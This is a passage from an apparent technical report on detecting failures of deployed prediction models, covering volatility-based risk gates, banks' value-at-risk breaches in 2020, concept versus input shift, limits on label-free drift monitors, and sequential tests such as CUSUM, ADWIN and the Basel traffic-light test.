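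Chicago Booth's *Understanding Momentum Crashes* reports that Daniel and Moskowitz compare these short positions to selling call options. A call option is a right to buy at a fixed price, so its seller gains a limited amount if the price falls but can lose a huge amount if it rises. A share in a nearly bankrupt company has a payoff similar to a call option's, since it can't fall below zero but can multiply in value if the company survives. Higher volatility makes a very large rise more likely, and therefore a very large loss for the short seller.

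Volatility therefore helps predict momentum crashes, because the market fall that raises it also leaves the strategy holding short positions in the stocks most likely to soar in a rebound. But Daniel and Moskowitz call the crashes only partly forecastable, and high volatility doesn't indicate when the rebound will start. The VIX also tends to fall as share prices recover, so a gate that reopened at the first drop in the VIX could put a fund back into the strategy in the middle of a momentum crash.

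### Banks' risk models in March 2020

The connection is even more direct in value-at-risk models, which banks use to estimate how much their trading positions could lose. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is a breach. If returns follow a normal distribution with an average near zero, the model sets this limit at 2.33 times its own volatility estimate, σ̂. When the true volatility is σ, the chance of a breach is:

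P(breach) = Φ(−2.33 × σ̂/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correct estimate, the chance is 1%. If volatility doubles before the model adjusts, the chance rises to about 12%, and if it triples, to about 22%. A jump in volatility is enough to make the model fail.

Volatility jumped in this way at the start of the Covid pandemic. The VIX rose 24.9 points on 12 March 2020 and peaked that month at 82.7, according to *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Even during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, it had risen by more than 7 points on only about one day in 100. In the first quarter of 2020, nine large US banks had 57 breaches, an average of 6.3 each. A correct 99% model would average about 0.6 per bank in a quarter. On the days of the breaches, the positions the banks already held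 lost $6.3 billion in total.

To find out whether better models would have coped, Abboud and colleagues tried several simple ones on an equal mix of shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. The best were GARCH models, which update the variance estimate after each day's return r:

σ²_{t+1} = ω + α r_t² + β σ_t²

A GARCH model with fresh data and coefficients re-estimated daily had six breaches. With coefficients fixed in 2019 it had nine, and when its data were also a week old it had 11. The fitted value of α, the coefficient that sets how strongly the volatility estimate reacts to the latest return, rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. A model fitted before the crash therefore reacted too weakly to each new shock.

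Whether the banks' models had failed depends on what they are compared with. The models had about ten times as many breaches as they were designed to have, but roughly as many as the best of the simple alternatives. Abboud and colleagues put the breaches down mainly to market conditions. *PRA statements on approach to VAR back-testing exceptions and exposure value* (Vester and Lovegrove, 2020) reports that the British regulator also noted breaches across the industry. A high VIX could have indicated that a bank's estimates were probably too low, but not whether its model was worse than other banks' models.

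The formula also shows that breaches depend less on the level of volatility than on the gap between actual volatility and the model's estimate. Once the estimate has caught up, markets can remain volatile without causing many breaches. This fits the record after the crash. According to *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, breaches among the banks that the trade publication Risk.net tracks did not exceed seven in any quarter from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021. A gate that compares the VIX with the model's volatility estimate would therefore make more sense than one with a fixed threshold.

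Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, tested both kinds of signal on data from individual trading desks. The level of the VIX and breaches in the previous ten business days both predicted further breaches. Recent breaches were a stronger predictor during the Covid crisis than in 2019. If the banks' models had made full use of available information, their estimates would already have reflected both signals, and neither would have predicted breaches. Operators of this type of model therefore have good reason to monitor both.

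### Cutting positions when volatility rises

These episodes differ in whether the cause of the failure also moves the indicator. A jump in volatility both makes a value-at-risk estimate too low and raises the VIX. A market crash also raises the VIX, and it leaves a momentum strategy exposed to a rebound while volatility is high. When funds leave crowded positions, their sales cause the loss. The VIX may not react unless the selling reaches the whole index or investors are already worried about the same trouble, as they may have been in 2007.

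Many investors skip this diagnosis and simply reduce their positions when volatility is high. There is a standard argument for doing so. An investor who weighs expected return μ against variance σ² holds a position of

w = μ / (γσ²)

where γ is the investor's aversion to risk. If variance doubles and the expected return stays the same, the investor should halve the position. If the expected return doubles too, the position should stay as it is. That could apply to strategies that earn more in volatile markets, such as the one Khandani and Lo simulated. The formula can thus recommend a smaller position when the model's predictions are as good as ever, so a cut in exposure is not evidence of failure.

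Momentum is a favourable case for stress indicators because its expected return falls in the same panics that raise its variance. Daniel and Moskowitz adjusted the position size using forecasts of momentum's average return and variance. This roughly doubled the strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility). They found similar results in other countries and asset classes.

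The evidence for a general rule is much weaker. Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, scaled positions each month by the inverse of the portfolio's variance in the previous month, and reported gains for the overall stock market and several well-known strategies. Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Performance of Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, examined 103 stock strategies and found that the scaled versions did not systematically beat the originals. Some combinations of scaled and unscaled portfolios looked better in hindsight, but choosing the right mix required later data. Combinations chosen using only data available at the time generally had lower Sharpe ratios than the original strategies.

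Both the momentum study and the general rule use the strategy's own volatility, which, unlike the VIX, is calculated from the returns on the positions the strategy's model chose. It is therefore not an environmental stress indicator in the sense used here. It can rise when crowded positions unwind in a calm market, but only after the strategy's returns have started to swing.

August 2007 shows how much that delay can matter. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy had a daily standard deviation of about 0.31% over the six trading days to 6 August, well below its 2006 level of 0.52%. A rule based on those six days would have entered the crisis with larger positions than usual, then cut them after the losses began and missed much of Friday's rebound. A rule that adjusted positions only at month-end would have held them constant all week, taking both the losses and the rebound, for a net loss of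 0.43%.

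## Why can a model fail with no visible change around it?

As the parcel example showed, a concept shift can raise a model's error rate while its inputs look the same. An input monitor then gives normal readings, however bad the predictions become.

### Splitting a rise in errors

Let P_t(x) be the share of cases with input x at time t, and r_t(x) the model's expected loss on those cases. If nobody alters the model, its expected loss changes between time 0 and time 1 by

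R_1 − R_0 = Σ_x [P_1(x) − P_0(x)] · r_0(x) + Σ_x P_1(x) · [r_1(x) − r_0(x)]

The first sum is the effect of new inputs at the old error rates, and the second is the effect of changed outcomes for the same inputs.

A bank might use a model that predicts which borrowers will repay and starts with the same error rates as the parcel model. Four in five applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed.

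| | Salaried: share, error rate | Self-employed: share, error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80%, 5% | 20%, 20% | 8% |
| New inputs | 70%, 5% | 30%, 20% | 9.5% |
| Changed outcomes | 80%, 5% | 20%, 45% | 13% |
| Both | 70%, 5% | 30%, 45% | 17% |

An input monitor could detect the extra self-employed applicants. But if outcomes change and inputs don't, the error rate rises by five percentage points and no input monitor can detect the rise.

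When both change, the error rate rises by nine points. The formula gives 1.5 points for new inputs and 7.5 for changed outcomes. An equally valid split measures the new inputs at the new error rates and the changed outcomes over the old mix of applicants, which gives 4 points for inputs and 5 for outcomes. The results differ because 2.5 points arise from both changes together, as there are more self-employed applicants and the model is worse at judging them.

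*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by comparing old and new error rates on a third mix of inputs, containing only cases that occur in both periods. This also avoids comparing error rates for cases that occur in only one period. For example, a bank that has just started lending abroad has no earlier error rate for foreign customers. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists have long used a similar split, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973, to explain differences between groups. All these versions need outcomes from the new period, so they can explain a failure only after those outcomes are known.

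The two effects can also cancel. If the self-employed share falls to 10% while their error rate rises to 35%, the overall rate stays at 8%, and only a breakdown by group reveals the problem.

A rise in errors doesn't prove that a better model exists. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* that a fixed model's loss can change while the best possible model stays the same, and that the best possible model can change without affecting the fixed model's loss. If borrowers start to repay more erratically, for example, every model makes more errors, and retraining can't restore the old error rate.

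### Variables that nobody recorded

The bank's model uses only the answers on the application form. Suppose its error rate for self-employed applicants depends on whether they rely on a single customer, which the form does not ask. The error rate is 10% for those with several customers and 60% for those with one. If one in five relies on a single customer, the group's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. If that share rises to 70%, the error rate becomes 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%, although the answers on the form look the same.

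If the form had included a question about customers, this change would have been an input shift, and a monitor could have detected it. So whether a change counts as an input shift or a concept shift depends partly on what the operator records.

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs of datasets and found that concept shifts were more prevalent in tables, while input shifts dominate in images. They attribute the difference to missing variables. A photograph usually contains everything needed to identify its subject, whereas a row in a table often lacks something that affects the outcome.

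*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion about tabular data from 172 pairs across eight datasets. It contrasts this with machine-learning research, which has focused heavily on input shifts. Both studies draw many pairs from a few datasets, so the counts overstate the independent evidence. The studies show that concept shift is common in tabular data, but not how often it causes deployed models to fail.

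In fraud detection, people may cause such failures deliberately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks in which fraudsters change their methods but keep the distribution of inputs the same, so monitors that don't use labels can't detect the change.

### The limit on monitors that read only inputs

Researchers on data streams have long called an input shift "virtual drift" and a concept shift "real drift". *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink's July paper, cites a 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues for the point that detecting real drift typically requires outcomes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise limits detection without labels to virtual drift and mixtures of virtual and real drift. Sanderink also cites Hinder and colleagues, who showed that looking for drift without labels amounts to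 testing whether the data depend on time. Under broad conditions, some test can detect any such dependence given enough data, but it has nothing to detect if the inputs don't depend on time.

Sanderink turns this distinction into a numerical limit on balanced accuracy. This is the average of two rates: the share of failing periods in which a detector gives a warning, and the share of working periods in which it stays silent. Guessing scores 0.5. The limit is

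balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · (1 + d_TV(Q_0, Q_1))

Q_0 is the distribution of a whole batch of inputs while the model works, and Q_1 the distribution while it fails. The total-variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q_0 and Q_1 give to any one set of batches. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof takes four steps:

1. A detector that reads only inputs gives a warning for some batches and not for others. Call the set of batches that trigger a warning A.
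2. The detector catches a failure with probability Q_1(A), and it is correctly silent with probability 1 − Q_0(A).
3. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these, ½ · [1 + Q_1(A) − Q_0(A)].
4. By definition, Q_1(A) − Q_0(A) cannot exceed d_TV(Q_0, Q_1), which gives the limit.

Processing the inputs first doesn't help. The model's confidence and the disagreement between two fixed models are both functions of the inputs, so a warning based on either still corresponds to some set A. The same argument applies to a monitor that accumulates evidence over many days, if Q_0 and Q_1 describe the whole sequence of inputs.

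When the bank's mix of applicants moves from 80:20 to 70:30, the distance for a single application is 0.10, so no detector can exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.55. For a batch of 100 independent applications, the distance is about 0.76 and the limit is about 0.88. A detector can reach that limit by giving a warning whenever at least 25 of the 100 applicants are self-employed. If the mix of applicants stays the same and only their outcomes change, the distance is zero for a batch of any size, and the limit stays at 0.5.

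Sanderink calls the mathematics elementary and the zero-distance case folklore. The July paper's main contribution is applying the mathematics to a particular kind of signal. A second model predicts how far the ranker will misplace each stock. Over 1,865 trading days, the average of these predictions identified bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

The limit alone doesn't explain that score, since market inputs do move. Another reason, according to Sanderink, is that the predictions for different stocks rise and fall together. If N scores each have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, their mean has variance σ² · [1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ρ]. With 84 stocks and a correlation of 0.2, the mean is about as precise as one from five independent stocks, and adding more stocks would barely improve it.

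### Altered pictures and relabelled pictures

Sanderink also tested the limit on image recognition, using a neural network that sorts small pictures into ten classes with 93.9% accuracy. One experiment used pictures altered in 19 ways, each at five levels of severity, which gave 95 batches of 10,000 pictures. In the other, Sanderink kept the same 10,000 pictures unchanged and shuffled their labels in 95 different ways.

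| Signal | AUROC, altered pictures | AUROC, relabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Eight measures that use no labels | 0.982–0.999 | 0.500 |
| Realised error | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The eight measures include the network's average confidence, the disagreement between two networks, and the average predicted error, which did poorly on stocks. On altered pictures, all eight separated low-accuracy batches from high-accuracy ones almost perfectly. Such methods can estimate accuracy before labels arrive if whatever harms the model also changes its inputs.

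The AUROC of exactly 0.500 for relabelled pictures follows from the design of the test, and any network and any collection of pictures would give the same result. Each measure depends only on the pictures and the networks, so it has the same value for all 95 sets of labels, even though the network's average loss ranged from 0.458 to 16.26. Every comparison between a good and a bad batch is therefore a tie, which AUROC counts as half. The perfect score for realised error is also expected, because it comes from comparing the network's errors with a verdict based on its accuracy.

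The relabelling test therefore illustrates the theorem but adds no evidence for it. It also doesn't show how common such changes are, since the correct label for thousands of cat pictures doesn't ordinarily become "lorry" while every pixel stays the same. The results on the altered pictures are more informative because the scores were high but could have been low. They suggest that the poor result on stocks wasn't simply due to a bad method, although the two settings differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

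### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies to signals computed from the inputs, but an operator may have other information. The parcel shop could read the carrier's announcement that the night shift is closing and expect late deliveries before any occur.

The VIX is also outside information for any model that doesn't use it as an input, so the theorem doesn't rule out detecting a failure from the VIX. The same proof applies to the VIX alone if Q_0 and Q_1 are its distributions while the model works and while it fails. The limit falls to 0.5 only if these distributions are the same, which is an empirical question. They clearly differed for banks' value-at-risk models in March 2020, because the jump in volatility that broke the models also raised the VIX.

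In Sanderink's system, the VIX percentile is one of 14 inputs to the model that predicts the ranker's errors. The theorem covers the VIX in this system, but a change in the VIX's distribution would still raise the limit above chance.

The distance also has to cover the inputs jointly. Suppose the incomes and debts of the bank's applicants are each distributed as before, but the largest debts now belong to the people with the lowest incomes. A monitor that checks each column separately would miss this change, while one that checks them together could detect it. A low score from one input monitor therefore does not prove that the inputs are unchanged.

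Real failures often change the inputs as well as the outcomes. Sanderink reports one such episode from the spring of 2026, after the main record had ended. The monitoring system used the population stability index (PSI), which sorts an input's values into bins and compares the old share p of each bin with the new share q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

The system flagged index values above 0.20 for review and treated values above 0.50 as critical. On 13 March the index was 1.93 for the stocks' recent volatility and 1.85 for their recent trading volume. The ranker was doing badly that quarter, with an average rank correlation of about −0.145. In the first weekly test after a broad tariff announcement on 2 April, the correlation was −0.604. The input monitor gave a warning during a real failure, but this is a single episode with four weekly signals, and Sanderink offers it only as an illustration.

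Over the longer record, Sanderink identified 39 occasions when the ranker's results deteriorated for several days, and classed 16 as visible in the inputs beforehand. An occasion counted as visible if a combined measure of drift in the inputs, scores and correlations was above its usual average over the preceding 20 days. Very roughly half of ordinary periods would meet that test, so 16 out of 39 is no sign that the inputs had moved unusually.

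The average predicted error did better in early 2024, with an AUROC of 0.750, which Sanderink attributes to a simultaneous input shift. The realised average also did well in that short period. An input-based signal can happen to work during a failure without contradicting the theorem, but 84 overlapping days are too few to rely on.

### Input shifts that do no harm

Input monitors also make the opposite error, warning about changes that don't affect the model's expected loss. For example, if cases move between two groups on which the model has the same error rate, the resulting changes in the loss formula cancel out.

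The PSI measures how far the inputs have moved, not whether the model handles the new ones worse. Suppose salaried customers start applying by phone instead of at a branch, and the model errs on 5% of them either way. If the phone's share rises from 10% to 60%, the PSI is about 1.30, far above the critical level of 0.50. The harmful move from 80:20 to 70:30 has a PSI of only 0.054, which wouldn't even trigger a review.

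*Failing Loudly* (2018) notes that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, whatever the type of shift.

A recent comparison shows how poorly many detectors do this. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing detectors and a new one, CALD, on 14 real shifts. The prediction models they used were designed for tabular data and learn a new task from labelled examples without retraining. They classed a shift as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 did. They set each detector to give a false alarm on about 5% of batches when there was no shift. The table shows average results for five of the detectors.

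| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest known cases | 86% | 86% |
| H-divergence, a test for changed distributions | 89% | 91% |
| MMD, another test for changed distributions | 94% | 83% |
| The model's own confidence | 95% | 55% |
| CALD, on the better of two models | 95% | 43% |

The distance measure raised alarms equally often whether or not the shift did harm, but its high detection rate would look impressive in a test that contained only harmful shifts. CALD briefly retrains the model's final layers to contradict the model's own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on known cases. This is easier when the new cases are unlike the known ones. CALD did best among these five, but it still raised alarms on more than two fifths of the benign batches. Nguyen and colleagues also used shifted data to help choose one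 of its settings, and an operator would not have such data in advance.

The 4.8-point cut-off for calling a shift "benign" is based on sampling error, not on how much loss a user could tolerate. Two of the benign shifts reduced accuracy by about 4.5 points, and a bank whose error rate rose from 8% to 12.5% would be unlikely to consider that harmless. But the finding doesn't depend on these borderline cases. On income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors gave an alarm on practically every batch.

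Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly. When the inputs alone shift, accuracy changes only if cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. Without labels, a monitor can't locate that region exactly, so it also reacts to movements elsewhere. They exclude concept shift from their analysis.

Some warnings don't reflect any shift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a simulation of 30-day monitoring, found that the PSI gave frequent false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200 cases. Small batches fill the bins unevenly by chance. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the expected PSI is roughly 9/n for a batch of n cases, even when nothing has changed. For 50 cases that is 0.18, close to the review level of 0.20.

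Monitoring more inputs increases the chance of a false alarm. If a bank tests 20 independent inputs a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one on 64% of days. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 20 tests. In the simulation, this substantially reduced false alarms but often caused the tests to miss real shifts.

Input shifts can still make a model fail. In Hinder and colleagues' experiments, an input shift alone significantly reduced accuracy in all but two combinations of eight model types and 11 datasets. In an extreme example they give, the right answer is "yes" whenever two numbers have the same sign. While the first number is always negative, a model that can only separate the answers with one straight line learns to answer "yes" when the second is negative. If the first number then becomes always positive, the model gets every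 case wrong, although the rule connecting inputs and outcomes has not changed.

Neither study shows how often input shifts do harm in practice, because Nguyen and colleagues selected their shifts for a benchmark and Hinder and colleagues created theirs artificially. An operator who detects a shift therefore has to find out how it affected the model's performance. *Failing Loudly* suggests labelling the cases that look most unlike the old data and checking the model's accuracy on them. A few dozen labels could reveal a serious loss of accuracy on these unfamiliar cases, but they could not reveal a concept shift among familiar ones, such as the bank's self-employed applicants.

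## How is realised performance monitored?

When outcomes change but inputs don't, an operator can detect the model's failure only by scoring its past predictions. These scores also vary by chance, so a monitor needs a rule for telling a chance drop from a model that has got worse.

### From predictions to a series of scores

The metric should be close to what the model is used for. When the rank correlation of Sanderink's stock ranker collapsed in 2024, a simulated portfolio that bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and shorted the ten lowest kept making money. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.34 according to one table in the February paper and 1.91 according to the text, compared with 3.12 in the earlier years. Rank correlation depends on the order of all 98 or so stocks, but the portfolio held only 20. A fund that trades only the extremes should monitor the difference in return between its highest-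 and lowest-ranked stocks. However, 14 monthly returns are too few to show that the portfolio was safe.

The baseline can be a fixed limit, the model's own error rate on a labelled test set, or the results of a simple rule on the same cases. Subtracting the rule's loss from the model's removes the effect of difficulties common to both. In the parcel shop's stormy week, the model's error rate rose, but monitoring this difference would have shown an improvement.

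A monitor at time t can use only predictions made up to t − τ, where τ is the maturation lag, because only matured labels count. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) calls this boundary the label frontier, and the accompanying software automatically tests that no accuracy calculation uses later predictions. Waiting matters even when some labels come early, because the early labels may differ from the rest. For example, parcels that arrive on time supply their labels sooner than late ones, so a shop that scored labels as they came in would count too few late parcels.

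### Weighted averages

The simplest way to reduce noise is to average the scores, giving recent ones more weight. An exponentially weighted moving average updates itself with each new score x:

m_t = (1 − λ) · m_{t−1} + λ · x_t, with λ = 1 − 2^(−1/H)

H is the half-life, the number of scores after which an old score has lost half its weight. Sanderink's ranker uses a half-life of 30 trading days, so λ is about 0.023. The ranker's measured average was 0.072 before the start of 2024 and 0.010 after it. If the true average fell suddenly from the first level to the second, the weighted average would be about halfway down, at 0.041, after 30 matured scores.

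If the scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the weighted average has standard deviation σ · √(λ/(2 − λ)). For a half-life of 30 this is 0.107σ, the same as for a plain average of about 87 scores. With a half-life of 10, the average reacts three times as fast, but its standard deviation rises to 0.186σ. Operators usually set the alarm threshold two or three of these standard deviations from the baseline, depending on how many false alarms they can tolerate. Sanderink's gate instead applies a cut-off to a rescaled index, without a stated false-alarm rate.

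### CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would mean little on their own. To detect a rise in the error rate x above its normal level μ, the operator calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum drift down towards zero while the model is working. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect. A common default is half a standard deviation, which tunes the chart to a shift of one standard deviation.

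Suppose the parcel shop sends about 180 parcels a day and normally gets 8% wrong. The daily error rate then has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. To detect a rise to 10%, the shop sets k at one point, so each day it adds the error rate minus 9. It sets h at ten points, or five standard deviations.

| Day | Error rate (%) | Error rate minus 9 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
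| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 10 | +1 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | +3 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | +1 | 7 |
| 10 | 13 | +4 | 11: alarm |

A chart that judged each day separately, with a limit three standard deviations above normal, would have stayed silent because no day reached 14%.

The usual measure of false alarms for these charts is the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. If the error rates are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives this CUSUM a false alarm about every 940 days. The day-by-day chart would give one about every 740 days, but it would take about 44 days on average to detect a rise to 10%, compared with about 10 for the CUSUM. The day-by-day chart is better suited to very large jumps. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a page of software documentation, recommends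 CUSUM for small shifts and gradual drift.

### DDM and ADWIN

CUSUM requires a known normal level. Two popular detectors from research on data streams estimate it from the incoming data. DDM, which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate p over all n cases so far and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a change at p_min + 3s_min.

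Because p averages over the whole history, DDM detects a change more slowly after a long good record. If the parcel model has made exactly 8% errors on 1,000 parcels and the rate then doubles, DDM detects the change after about 280 more parcels. If the model has made 8% errors on 10,000 parcels, detection takes about 730 more. A slow decline is even harder to detect, since each small rise in the error rate barely changes the average.

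ADWIN, published by Bifet and Gavaldà in 2007, keeps a window of recent scores and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. It drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ is the chosen error probability. With 1,000 parcels in each part and δ = 0.05, the averages must differ by about 11 percentage points. A version that takes the variance of the scores into account lowers this to about 8. The window grows while nothing changes, which makes ADWIN more sensitive, and it shrinks after a change, so old successes don't hide new errors for long.

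Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that ADWIN's guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but not over the life of a model, because the number of windows keeps growing. ADWIN nevertheless did well in Farran's simulation of 10,000 data streams, each with a change after 2,500 observations. It gave a false alarm before the change in 0.9% of streams, compared with 9.2% for DDM. When the change began in one region of the inputs and spread, ADWIN still detected it in 99.1% of streams, but DDM in only 22%.

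Two features of the simulation limit what we can conclude from it about DDM and slow decline. DDM needs right-or-wrong scores, so Farran counted any numerical error above the training median as wrong, which gives a working model an error rate of about 50%. In the "gradual" scenario, half the observations come from the new conditions as soon as the change starts, so the change is closer to two abrupt steps than to a slow decline.

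Page–Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM, gave false alarms in 99.6% of Farran's streams. Farran ran every established detector with its library's default settings, so the figure probably reflects an unsuitable threshold more than a bad method. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, calibrated Page–Hinkley first and measured false-alarm rates of 8% and 3% on two datasets. But the calibrated version missed most cases where the grader became slightly more lenient.

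### Forecast breakdowns

Economists ask a similar question about forecasting models. In 2009 Giacomini and Rossi proposed a test for a "forecast breakdown", which compares the loss on new forecasts with the loss on the data used to fit the model. The difference is the surprise loss:

SL_t = L_t − L̄

L_t is the loss on a new forecast and L̄ the average loss on the fitting data. If the model is refitted, each forecast has the L̄ of the version that made it. For n forecasts, the test statistic is the average surprise divided by its standard error:

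z = √n · mean(SL) / σ̂

A one-sided test at the 5% level counts a breakdown when z is above 1.64. Suppose the parcel model made 6% errors on its training data and 8% on 400 new parcels. The average surprise is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.36 points, ignoring uncertainty in the training figure. This gives a z of about 1.5, which is not quite enough evidence of a breakdown.

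Unlike a plain comparison of averages, this test can allow for correlation between successive losses through the estimate σ̂, which matters for overlapping forecasts. It also uses the loss on the fitting data as its baseline, which is usually too low because the model has adapted to chance patterns in those data. A significant surprise can therefore result from overfitting alone, without any later change in the world. An operator who wants to detect only later decline should use a baseline from cases the model did not see in training.

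### Tests that allow constant checking

The standard version of the breakdown test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, but monitoring requires running it repeatedly. With a separate 5% test each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. *Who Drifted* calls a rolling test of this kind the industry default and reports that it gave false alarms on 75% and 67% of streams in which nothing changed.

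A Bonferroni correction for all future checks would make each one very insensitive. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, instead uses a confidence bound that holds at every moment simultaneously. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 and a tolerance, ε_tol, for how much worse the model may become.
2. From labelled test cases, calculate an upper bound U on the model's original expected loss.
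3. After each new label, calculate a lower bound L_t on the average expected loss since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε_tol.

If U fails with probability at most δ_S, and the probability that any lower bound in the sequence fails is at most δ_T, then the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This limit holds even if the operator checks the results after every parcel for years.

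The tolerance separates harmful from harmless change. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 test cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With the same margin and a tolerance of five points, the parcel shop would get an alarm only once the lower bound passed 8 + 2.5 + 5 = 15.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also altered pictures of handwritten digits in several ways, using a ten-point tolerance. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest alteration to a human eye.

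The uncertainty in U and L_t adds to the tolerance, so a shop that sets a five-point tolerance will in practice accept more. The average since deployment also still includes old successes, so it responds slowly to a decline. After 1,000 parcels at 8%, a jump to 20% wouldn't bring the average above 13% until more than 700 further parcels had matured.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current expected loss instead of the average since deployment. Their method resembles a gambler betting that the model's loss is above a limit ε. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which changes with each loss z:

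M_t = M_{t−1} · [1 + λ_t · (z_t − ε)]

The stake λ_t may depend only on earlier results and must be below 1/ε, so that wealth stays positive. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, the bets are fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so the operator raises an alarm if wealth reaches that level.

Suppose the parcel shop tolerates a 10% error rate and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a stake of 10/9, each error doubles the wealth and each correct prediction reduces it by a ninth. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. At the usual 8%, the gambler loses on average. At 20%, wealth grows by about 4.5% per parcel and reaches the alarm level of 20 after roughly 70 parcels.

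That calculation assumes the error rate rises on the first day. If the model works well for a long time first, a fixed stake loses nearly all the wealth, which then has to be won back after the model fails. Timans and colleagues therefore set the stake from recent results and bet nothing while the average loss is below the limit. In their tests on real data, including satellite images from successive years, a running average that wasn't corrected for repeated checking raised premature alarms. Of the methods that control false alarms, their betting rule generally detected violations soonest.

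Other versions adapt the idea to scarce labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones, and uses the true labels to correct the bias in the machine-made ones. The method keeps the guarantee, but most of the experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which many operators would find too high. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that applies a similar method to weekly batches. Its guarantee is only approximate and requires enough human labels in every batch.

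Some always-valid tests respond to harmless changes too. Farran's PITMonitor checks where each outcome falls within the model's predicted range of outcomes. It raises an alarm if the pattern of these positions changes, even if the model's stated uncertainty has become more accurate. The operator therefore has to inspect the pattern to see whether the model has got better or worse. PITMonitor gave false alarms in 3.8% of the simulated streams, within its 5% limit.

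A limit on the probability of ever giving a false alarm also differs from CUSUM's average run length, which is the average time between false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that starting a new always-valid test at every observation gives a change detector with a guaranteed average run length of 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, that is only 20 observations, so an operator who wants an average of 940 days between false alarms needs a δ of about 0.001.

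### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks apply one of the oldest formal monitors of realised performance to their value-at-risk models. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, requires a bank to count its breaches over the last 250 trading days. A 99% model should have 2.5 on average. If the days are independent and the chance of a breach is p, the probability of exactly k breaches is

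P(K = k) = C(250, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(250−k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The committee divides the results into a green zone of 0 to 4 breaches, an amber zone of 5 to 9 (yellow in older versions) and a red zone of 10 or more. The probabilities below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| True coverage of the model | Expected breaches | Green | Amber | Red |
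|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
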